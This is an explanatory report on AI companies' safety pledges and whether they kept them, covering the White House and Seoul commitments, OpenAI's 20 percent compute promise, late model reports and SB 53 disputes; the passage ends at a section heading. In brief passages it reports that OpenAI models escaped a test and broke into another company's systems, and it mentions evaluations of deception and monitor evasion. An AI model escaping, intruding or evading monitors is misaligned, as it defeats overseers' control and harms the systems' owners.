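# The record of AI companies in keeping, revising and breaking their safety pledges

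## The pledges and how outsiders check them

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, have made public promises about safety. They have said they will test new models for dangerous abilities, publish the results, put money and computing power into safety research and, in some cases, stop building or releasing a model they cannot make safe. For most of this period, no American law required any of this. Governments that wanted to influence the technology before passing laws asked for promises, and the companies made them. Outsiders have been trying since then to work out which promises the companies kept.

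Most of the pledges come from three sources. Two are lists that companies signed at the request of governments, one at the White House in July 2023 and the other at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. The third is the safety policies that companies write for themselves. A few pledges come from elsewhere, and the best known of these is OpenAI's promise to devote 20 percent of its computing power to safety research.

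### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first companies to accept the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised to have insiders and outside experts attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and to share what they learn about risks with one another and with governments. They also promised to protect their unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) and to reward outsiders who report flaws. The other four commitments concern public trust: marking AI-generated audio and images as such, reporting the abilities and limits of each significant new model, researching harms such as bias and loss of privacy, and applying AI to problems like cancer and climate change.

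Some of the pledges are fairly exact. A report on a new model has to include the safety tests the company ran, the model's significant limitations and the results of adversarial testing. Companies now usually publish these reports as system cards or model cards. Others are hardly promises, such as the one in which companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams".

Commitments about particular models apply only to models more powerful overall than those already released in July 2023, such as GPT-4 or Claude 2. The companies intended the commitments to last only until regulation on much the same subjects came into force. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, found no enforcement mechanism in the document, but noted that a company that breaks a public promise may have to answer to the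 Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, for deceiving the public.

A wider group of companies signed the Seoul commitments, formally the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The sixteen that signed in May 2024 included Zhipu.ai from China, Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Elon Musk's xAI. The UK government, which had announced the commitments jointly with South Korea, added more signatories in February 2025, and the total is now twenty. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an archived copy of the full text. The central commitment is that each company will publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. In it, the company must set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, explain how it will stay below them, and say what it will do if a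 model reaches one. If no safeguard can bring the risk down, the signatories promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

That is a much stronger promise than anything on the White House list, but the companies set the thresholds themselves. They may also change their approach if they do so publicly and give reasons, and they may withhold commercially sensitive information if disclosing it would do more harm than good. A signatory can therefore rewrite much of what it promised and still comply with the letter of the Seoul text.

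A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it will apply when it finds them. It centers on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are supposed to apply. For example, a company might decide that a model able to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon needs tighter security and stronger filters before release. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) eight months before the Seoul summit, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Some frameworks include a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not in place. Each company runs its own tests, judges whether its models have crossed a threshold, and can rewrite the thresholds.

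None of these pledges carried a penalty when the companies made them, but California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

A pledge of this sort can end in one of four ways.

- The company has kept it, if it did what it promised when the promise fell due. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, found that every signatory had joined a forum for sharing safety information, as the White House list required.
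- The company has revised it, if it openly changed the promise before it fell due. Anthropic did this when it softened its pause commitment in the third version of its RSP.
- The company has broken it, if the promise fell due and the company did not meet it. Zhipu.ai, now called Z.ai, signed at Seoul and still had no published framework in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).
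- The pledge is uncheckable, if it is too vague or the relevant facts are too secret for an outsider to judge. Few people outside a company can tell how well it guards its model weights.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, of Brown, Harvard and Stanford, made the most systematic attempt to check the White House commitments. They scored sixteen companies: the original seven, eight that signed in September 2023 (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI) and Apple, which signed in July 2024. They split the eight commitments into thirty yes-or-no indicators, each a phrase taken from the White House text. A company earned a point if its own public documents showed it had done what the phrase describes.

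The researchers counted only material that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. They left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis, arguing that this is fairer because each company then controls its own score by deciding what to disclose. Two of the researchers separately marked all 480 combinations of company and indicator, with a source and a quotation for each mark, and the whole team settled the disagreements. The two agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6 percent. About half of all the marks were positive, so two people marking at random would have agreed about half the time, and the marks evidently depended a good deal on judgement.

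The White House text commits companies to empowering their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse of a company's products. It does not say what empowering them would involve, so the researchers had to devise a test. A company passes if it explicitly identifies such a team and its documents indicate that the team has adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Google and Inflection passed because they had built trust and safety assessments into the steps before a product launch and had authorised their teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users. The other fourteen companies, including OpenAI, failed. The test covers only what the documents describe, not how often a Google team, for example, has actually held up a launch.

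OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest with 13 percent. The average was 52.3 percent in the August 2025 preprint and 53.3 percent in the version published that October. Small gaps between companies are not very reliable. The preprint gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft 83.3 percent each, but in the published version Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic 80 percent and Microsoft 73.3 percent, even though the cut-off for evidence was the same.

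The larger differences are more stable. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry association for safety, averaged 74 percent in the published version, and the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. The researchers suspect that the early signatories' practices fit the commitments better. Companies with large policy departments probably also publish more about themselves, and nobody can separate the two explanations using scores based on published documents.

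Companies scored worst on securing model weights, with an average of 17 percent and eleven companies at zero. (The published version also gives the average as 22.9 percent in one place, but only the lower figure fits the company scores it reports.) Only Anthropic disclosed a program against insider threats. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies to get the point for sharing information with the government, for agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models.

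That 17 percent does not show that companies broke their promises, because only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, obliges them to disclose anything. A company could do everything it promised on security, say nothing about it for fear of helping an attacker, and score zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they reply that for each indicator on weight security, at least one company published enough to pass, so the others could probably disclose more without harm.

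The scores could equally err in the companies' favour, because any constructive step on paper earns the point, whatever else the company does. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation on its platforms. Most companies got full marks for watermarking, many of them because they make no audio or image models. For indicators about a particular model, the researchers looked only at each company's flagship at the end of 2024, so a missing report on another model would not have lowered the company's score.

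Bug bounties, the rewards that companies offer outsiders for finding flaws, are a good test of how much a point is worth. A year after the first signing, Transformer reported in *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that OpenAI's bounty program excluded problems with its models, although the commitment covered them. The programs at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training. Wang and colleagues list the five indicators that OpenAI failed, and neither of the two on bounties is among them. The likelier reason OpenAI didn't fail those two is that the commitment is worded so loosely that a bounty excluding many kinds of model flaw "arguably complies", as Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer. OpenAI may instead have widened its program in the months between the two reports.

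The scores are better evidence of how much each company tells the public than of whether it kept its promises, so OpenAI's 83 percent does not mean that it kept 83 percent of them, and Apple's 13 percent does not mean that it broke the rest. A company may get a zero because it broke a pledge or because nobody could check it, and it may get a point for keeping a pledge in the weakest possible form. Readers have to check each promise separately to learn whether a company kept it.

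### Two wider scorecards

Stein-Perlman ran his own scorecard, AI Lab Watch, which he began in 2024 as a one-person project with no funding or affiliation. Unlike the other scorecards, it used public information to score companies on actions he thought they should take against extreme risks, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities, preparing for models that might deceive their developers, and protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers. In the version he rebuilt in May 2025, the best scores were 44 percent for dangerous-capability testing and 5 percent for security.

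These low scores reflect one researcher's standard, and the companies had promised few of the actions he scored. Stein-Perlman also listed company commitments on the site, but he explained in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' commitments* that the list was not connected to the scorecard. The home page described the scores and weights as "largely judgment calls", and Stein-Perlman (2025), in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, said that he saw the site mostly as a collection of information. One reader there asked what a score of 50 percent meant. Like Wang and colleagues, Stein-Perlman had trouble assessing security. He shared the impression that Google protected its systems better than OpenAI or Anthropic did, but he had no good way to show it from public evidence. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025.

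The most prominent scorecard still running is the AI Safety Index, first published in 2024 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The July 2026 edition assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public material and a survey it sent to the companies. Seven outside reviewers, most of them academics, then gave each company a letter grade in each domain, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged the results. "Existential safety", one of the three domains most relevant to safety pledges, covers roughly whether a company has a credible plan for keeping control of AI far more capable than today's.

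| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
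| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

Not answering the reviewers' survey probably hurts a company's ranking here too. Axios reports in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that five of the nine companies answered. The four that did not, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, rank in the bottom four places. They may well be the least careful of the nine, but they also gave the reviewers the least information.

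The reviewers graded companies on their present conduct, not on whether they had kept their promises, but two of the index's findings do concern promises. The Future of Life Institute found that four leading companies have weakened their pledges to pause. It also found that between 2024 and 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models and began to seek defence partnerships, as xAI and Mistral were already doing.

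The companies set those bans themselves; neither the White House list nor the Seoul text forbids military use. A company revises its pledge if it announces the end of such a ban, but breaks it if it takes military work while the ban still stands. Anthropic still restricts the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the panel criticised it for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he did not know how the military had used the company's system. Krishan (2026) reports in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that Amodei also said that even if the system had been used in the strike, this would not cross the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

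The institute behind the index has campaigned for years for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and Axios noted that several of its reviewers, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and David Krueger of the University of Montreal, share its concerns. Because reviewers use their own discretion in weighting the evidence, their views must affect the grades, especially in existential safety, where a reviewer who thought the danger remote would presumably have graded more generously. Their views matter much less for findings of fact, such as which companies have published a safety framework.

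Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises open models. It publishes its weights, so customers can adapt its models and add the safety controls they need. It also sees outside scrutiny of open models as a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone. The objection has some merit, because an index of company conduct gives little credit for safeguards that customers add. But DeepSeek and Z.ai also release open weights and scored a little higher, and a company can release open weights and still publish a safety framework, as Mistral pledged to do at Seoul.

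None of these scorecards tracks individual promises from the day a company makes them to the day they fall due. The closest thing to such a tracker is Watchtower, a dashboard where the Midas Project, a watchdog group, logs changes to companies' safety policies and violations of them.

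## OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its compute

OpenAI made its 20 percent pledge on 5 July 2023, about two weeks before the White House published its list. The list did not include the pledge, so it did not count toward OpenAI's first place in the White House study. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new research team led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The team had four years to work out how to align a superintelligence, an AI system much smarter than any human, and OpenAI pledged roughly 20 percent of its computing power to the effort.

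Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Compute is scarce, so using it for safety experiments leaves less for training new products.

Leike's team needed a lot of compute because it planned to automate alignment research. At the time, companies aligned their models mainly by having people compare answers and training the models towards the ones people preferred. Leike expected this to fail once models did work too complicated for people to judge. The team therefore planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human expert, check that it could be trusted, and set it to work on aligning superintelligence. In the process, the team would use AI systems to find faults in other AI systems' output, automatically search the internals of large models, and deliberately train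 some models to misbehave to see whether its tests caught them. In *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Leike told Daniel Filan (2023) that the aim was to "turn compute into alignment". If the automated researcher worked, the team could get more research done by giving it more compute.

Leike and Sutskever stated the pledge twice in their announcement. At the top, just after mentioning the new team, they wrote that OpenAI was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, they wrote that the same 20 percent would go "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", and that they expected many teams to contribute. The second version adds a time limit and gives the compute to a broader recipient.

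Leike clarified some of this two weeks later in an interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said "secured to date" covered everything OpenAI then had access to plus everything it had ordered. The compute was for the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team", since another team might take a method Leike's group had developed and use a lot of compute to scale it up. He did not give a total or a timetable.

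### The team runs short

Less than a year later the team no longer existed. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The team got far less through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra GPU time between budgets, but executives routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

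The team published some research, including a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the compute shortage held up the team's more ambitious ideas.

Five of the sources said that the trouble got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, with Sutskever voting in favour, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman came back, and Sutskever left the board and never returned to work. The team had lost the one person with enough standing to argue for its share. Another source said that the team had been short of compute from the beginning. If so, the boardroom fight cannot explain the shortfall, and OpenAI was giving the team too little compute while Sutskever was still there to object.

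OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. On 17 May Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported the same day, in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

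OpenAI said it was moving the researchers into its wider research arm instead of keeping them apart. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes took the argument for this change seriously but granted that critics had good reason for doubt. Researchers who sit beside the people building new models may well have more influence on that work. But the reorganisation also made the pledge harder to track, since there was no longer a team whose budget anyone could compare with 20 percent.

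### How good the evidence is

Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time put at risk the shares of former staff who criticised it, though Altman said he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it. Some of the sources may have been angry about how the team had ended. Still, six people agreed on the main point, and Leike confirmed the shortage of compute under his own name, though without figures. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

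In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?* According to a summary by Tech Brew, the reporters found that the Superalignment team had received about 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware. If that figure is a share of chips, the team's share of processing power was even lower, because older chips do less work in an hour than new ones.

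Tech Brew did not say where the figure came from or what it was a percentage of. The investigation drew on memos by Sutskever and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, but Amodei's notes can't be the source because he had left OpenAI before the team existed. The figure fits what Kahn's sources described.

Altman had ample chance to give his side, since he sat for numerous interviews with the reporters, as Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026) noted. His remarks on safety in Tech Brew's summary are vague. He said OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". When the reporters asked to meet researchers working on existential safety, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." One representative's reply is weak evidence about what researchers at a large company work on, but it hardly suggests a well-known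 programme using a fifth of OpenAI's compute.

### The senators' question

OpenAI gave its fullest public answer in the summer of 2024. In a U.S. Senate letter (2024) dated 22 July, Brian Schatz of Hawaii and four other senators asked the company twelve questions. The first was whether it would honour its commitment "to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was devoting.

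The senators had loosened the pledge in their question, which made it easier to answer yes. They left out "secured to date" and replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety, a much broader category.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered on 31 July that the company was upholding its promise, NDTV (2024) reported. His letter still limited the pledge to computing resources already secured, but changed the four years to "a multi-year period". He said OpenAI had always intended the pledge to cover safety work across the company, not just one team. He did not give an amount or a schedule, or say what the company had spent so far. Altman repeated the message on X, promising at least 20 percent of "the computing resources" to "safety efforts across the entire company", but left out the July 2023 limit.

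Kwon had a point about the team. The announcement mentions many teams, and Leike had told Wiblin much the same in 2023, when he had no reason to make excuses. But neither the announcement nor Leike had promised compute for safety in general. The announcement describes the new team's work as additional to OpenAI's existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safer and to prevent misuse. Stopping ChatGPT from helping a fraudster would therefore count towards the 20 percent under Altman's wording but not under the 2023 wording. The same is true of a good deal of later spending. In August 2026, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI said that a new monitoring system added about 20 percent to the compute used by the work it covered. That percentage is measured against the monitored work alone, but a company counting all "safety efforts"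 could include the compute used for monitoring.

### Twenty percent of what?

Most people took the pledge to mean a fifth of everything OpenAI had, year after year. Wiblin said in introducing his interview that OpenAI would give the project "over 20% of their computational resources". The South China Morning Post wrote of 20 percent of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which sounds like a share of all its future compute. Even Leike shortened the pledge when he posted that week that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

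The difference is very large for a fast-growing company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023. The pledge is then 20 units, or 5 a year if OpenAI spreads them evenly over four years. Suppose also that its total compute doubles each year, from 100 units in the first year to 800 in the fourth.

One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it was supposed to get 5 percent a year for four years or 20 percent in each of the four. The higher figure makes sense if "compute" means machines, because a fifth of the machines OpenAI had in 2023 would provide a fifth of its 2023 computing capacity every year.

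| Year from July 2023 | OpenAI's total compute | A fifth of the 2023 compute, spread over four years | A fifth of the 2023 compute, every year | A fifth of all compute, every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 5 (5%) | 20 (20%) | 20 (20%) |
| Second | 200 | 5 (2.5%) | 20 (10%) | 40 (20%) |
| Third | 400 | 5 (1.25%) | 20 (5%) | 80 (20%) |
| Fourth | 800 | 5 (0.6%) | 20 (2.5%) | 160 (20%) |
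| All four | 1,500 | 20 (1.3%) | 80 (5.3%) | 300 (20%) |

On these numbers, the popular reading amounts to fifteen times as much compute as the narrowest one. Some people had noticed the problem within two weeks of the announcement, and Wiblin raised it with Leike. OpenAI's compute was growing every year, he said, so 20 percent of what it had secured so far might end up small next to 20 percent of what it would have later. Leike replied that the better comparison was with what the company had spent on alignment before, and that the pledge was far more than a threefold increase. Even if that was true, the pledged compute could still have amounted to around 1 percent of the company's total by the end.

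The reported 1 to 2 percent would be 1 to 2 units in the first year, the only year the team existed. The popular reading and the reading based on machines both required 20 units that year. Even the narrowest reading required 5 units if OpenAI spread the compute evenly, or a little over 4 for the ten months the team lasted, and the reported share is less than half of either amount.

But OpenAI never promised to spread the compute evenly over the four years. Kahn's source mentioned a third possibility, in which the team would get 1 or 2 percent in each of the first three years and most of the rest in the fourth. The reported figure matches what the team would have received under that plan. OpenAI could have given the team 2 units a year for three years and the other 14 in the fourth, when 14 units would be less than 2 percent of the company's compute. On this reading, OpenAI has until July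 2027 to keep its promise.

### A verdict

If OpenAI promised the compute to the Superalignment team, it broke that promise. The team received a small fraction of the compute and could not receive the rest once the company disbanded it. Many readers of the announcement's opening lines would have thought the promise was to the team, and its members evidently expected much more than they got.

The full text supports a weaker promise, that OpenAI would use 20 percent of the compute it had secured by July 2023 for superintelligence alignment, through any team, before July 2027. Outsiders cannot check whether it is keeping this promise, because Kahn's sources and the New Yorker's figure cover only one team in its first year, and OpenAI has published nothing about how much compute its other teams have used. Those teams seem unlikely to have made up the difference early on, because Leike expected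 them to use the compute to scale up methods that his team had developed, and his team was short of compute to develop them.

The pledge does not count as revised either. OpenAI widened it from superintelligence alignment to safety in general, but Kwon presented the wider version as what the company had always meant.

OpenAI could have made the pledge checkable with four additions:

- A baseline. Leike explained what "secured to date" included, but OpenAI never published the amount.
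- A schedule. With a minimum for each year, the shortfall would have been plain by July 2024, and the team could have pointed to it when executives refused its requests.
- A named recipient, either the team or a defined kind of research, with a rule about whether work on current products counts.
- A published account of what the company had spent, at least once a year.

If OpenAI wanted to keep its total compute secret for commercial reasons, it could have shown the figures to an outside auditor and published only the percentage.

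## Promised safety documents: published, late or missing

Promises to publish documents are easier to check than promises of computing power, because anyone can see whether and when a company published a document. Each company that signed the Seoul commitments promised a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, and each company that signed the White House commitments promised a report on every significant new model.

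### The Seoul deadline

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed safety frameworks in 2023. Its list of companies that have published one, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes twelve of the twenty signatories. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs by the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published in the eight days before the deadline of 10 February 2025. The other six are Naver, G42, Cohere, Magic, Nvidia and xAI, though xAI had only a draft ready in time.

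Six other signatories published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM summarised its existing AI governance and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither company among the twelve. Four of the twenty signatories (01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia) signed after the summit and had less time. Ten of the original sixteen are among METR's twelve.

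A company can publish a framework that lacks the thresholds or the promise to halt that it agreed to at Seoul. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks. Nine contain capability thresholds, all but those of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Only the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have all three elements.

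Even those six qualify their promises. Meta, for example, promises to protect its most dangerous models from theft only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

For its Seoul Commitment Tracker, The Midas Project applied a stricter test, checking whether each of the sixteen original signatories had publicly fulfilled every component of the commitment. It also graded the quality of each policy. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) announced that ten of the sixteen had fallen short, among them Meta, Mistral and xAI. Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The group found vague risk thresholds in every company's policy, including OpenAI's and Microsoft's.

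Meta, Mistral and xAI fell short in different ways. Mistral and xAI broke their promises. Mistral had no framework, and by the deadline xAI had only a draft, which covered only future models. Meta published a complete document on time, with thresholds and conditions for stopping, so the complaint against it must be about the document's contents. Whether those contents are adequate is a matter of judgement, but Meta has the better claim to have kept the promise, at least in a weak form.

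xAI finished its framework in August 2025. Mistral was still missing from METR's count that December, and it got an F for safety frameworks in the AI Safety Index of July 2026.

### Late and missing model reports

Companies often published a model's safety report on the day they released the model. In 2025, Anthropic did so for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI did so for GPT-4.5 and its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. Four other releases that year did not have a same-day report.

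| Release | Company | Available from | Safety document | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research | OpenAI | 2 February 2025 | 25 February | 23 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February | 24 February | None |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 27 February | 27 February | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 25 March | 16 April | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 14 April | No system card | n/a |
| o3 and o4-mini | OpenAI | 16 April | 16 April | None |
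| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July | 20 August | 42 days |

Google defended the delay by saying that Gemini 2.5 Pro was an experimental release and that a model card would follow when the model became generally available. The White House pledge covers public releases of significant new models, with no exception for experimental ones, and within days of the launch Google was offering this one free to anyone with an account. But the pledge sets no date for the report, so Google can say that it kept its word, although people used the model for three weeks without a safety report. The first card was thin, and Google published a fuller one on 28 April, 34 days after the release.

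That August, sixty UK parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them. The White House commitments would have given the letter a stronger basis, because they require a report on each model. The Seoul signatories promised to be open about how they carry out their frameworks and how outsiders take part in assessing risk, but they did not promise such reports.

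OpenAI first offered deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, only to subscribers on its most expensive plan. It published the system card 23 days later, when it extended the tool to cheaper plans, but the first subscribers were also members of the public. The delay mattered more than usual because, according to a passage from OpenAI that METR quotes, versions of deep research without safeguards were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats.

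Of the four cases, GPT-4.1 comes closest to a broken pledge. OpenAI never published a system card for it. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model did not need a separate card because it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence. This argument had some merit, since OpenAI released the more capable o3, with a card, two days later. However, the White House pledge covers models more capable than those of July 2023, whether or not they are the best available when released, and GPT-4.1 was much more capable than GPT-4. A month after launch, OpenAI put some safety results for GPT-4.1 on a public web page, but this was less than the report it had promised.

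xAI took longest over Grok 4, but it had never signed the White House list, and the Seoul text did not oblige it to publish a model card. The deadline it plainly missed was one of its own. Its draft framework of February 2025 promised a revised version within three months. That made it due on 10 May, and xAI published it on 20 August, the same day as the Grok 4 card and 102 days late. In July Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the company, had said that xAI did test Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. Until the card appeared, nobody outside could see the results.

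### California makes the promises binding

Under California's SB 53, each large developer writes its own safety rules but must follow them, and it must not make misleading statements about its compliance. According to the law firm O'Melveny, a developer must also publish a transparency report each time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and a large developer must include a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risk. The state's Attorney General enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

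This law would make both of the excuses from 2025 harder to use. It ties the report to deployment, so a company could not easily justify a three-week delay. It also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a company cannot exempt a model just by calling it something else. Outsiders would still have trouble applying that test to a model like GPT-4.1, because OpenAI does not publish the model's training compute.

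The first public accusation came within six weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. For a model at that level, the framework called for extra safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI answered that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the company also called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the model's system card.

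That clarification arrived with the model, when the promise was already due, so it does not count as revising the promise in advance. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. Even on OpenAI's reading, whether it kept the promise depends on how autonomous the model was, and OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive test for that. It relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

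### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, as its official framework under SB 53. It covers four kinds of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning people can no longer direct, modify or shut down a model. It also describes risk tiers numbered one to three.

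OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not assigned any of the three models a tier in any category. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the models' system cards do not mention the tiers. If each model counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

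OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53, and pointed out that it had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The Midas Project replied that the framework has no category for loss of control. Readers most wanted an assessment of that risk because, two months before Astra's release, OpenAI models had escaped from a test and broken into another company's systems.

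OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives the company more discretion than the allegation suggests. It commits OpenAI to estimating risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". It defines three tiers for cyber offence, for weapons and for loss of control, but none for manipulation, so OpenAI could hardly have assigned one there. It describes the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, except where they concern AI improving itself. OpenAI promises to publish "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reporting when a model launches, but the framework does not explicitly say that the details will include a tier.

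The same document says that OpenAI reviews the tiers for each category before it accepts a model's remaining risk. If OpenAI followed its procedure, its staff either placed Astra in a tier for loss of control or decided that doing so was not practicable, but the public does not know which.

Readers lose little information about weapons and hacking. The second and third weapons tiers repeat, almost word for word, the "High" and "Critical" biological thresholds of the Preparedness Framework, so readers can easily match them. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) explains the rating as a potential ability to find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems, which is close to the framework's third cyber tier.

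Loss of control cannot be translated in this way, except for self-improvement, which the Preparedness Framework tracks. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which OpenAI published on the day it released the model, does contain relevant evidence. It has long chapters on alignment and on how well people can monitor the model, with tests of deception and of evading monitors, and evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. Some of these tests bear directly on the second loss-of-control tier, which a model reaches partly by reliably evading detection. Six days later OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI did not state a tier, which would have shown readers what it concluded from this evidence.

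The charge is therefore strongest for loss of control and weakest for manipulation. The qualifier "where appropriate and practicable" may be enough to protect OpenAI in court, and it makes the promise almost impossible to check. The company has not changed its general approach since. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, again organises its assessment around the Preparedness Framework's three categories: biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and self-improvement.

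### What the authorities have done

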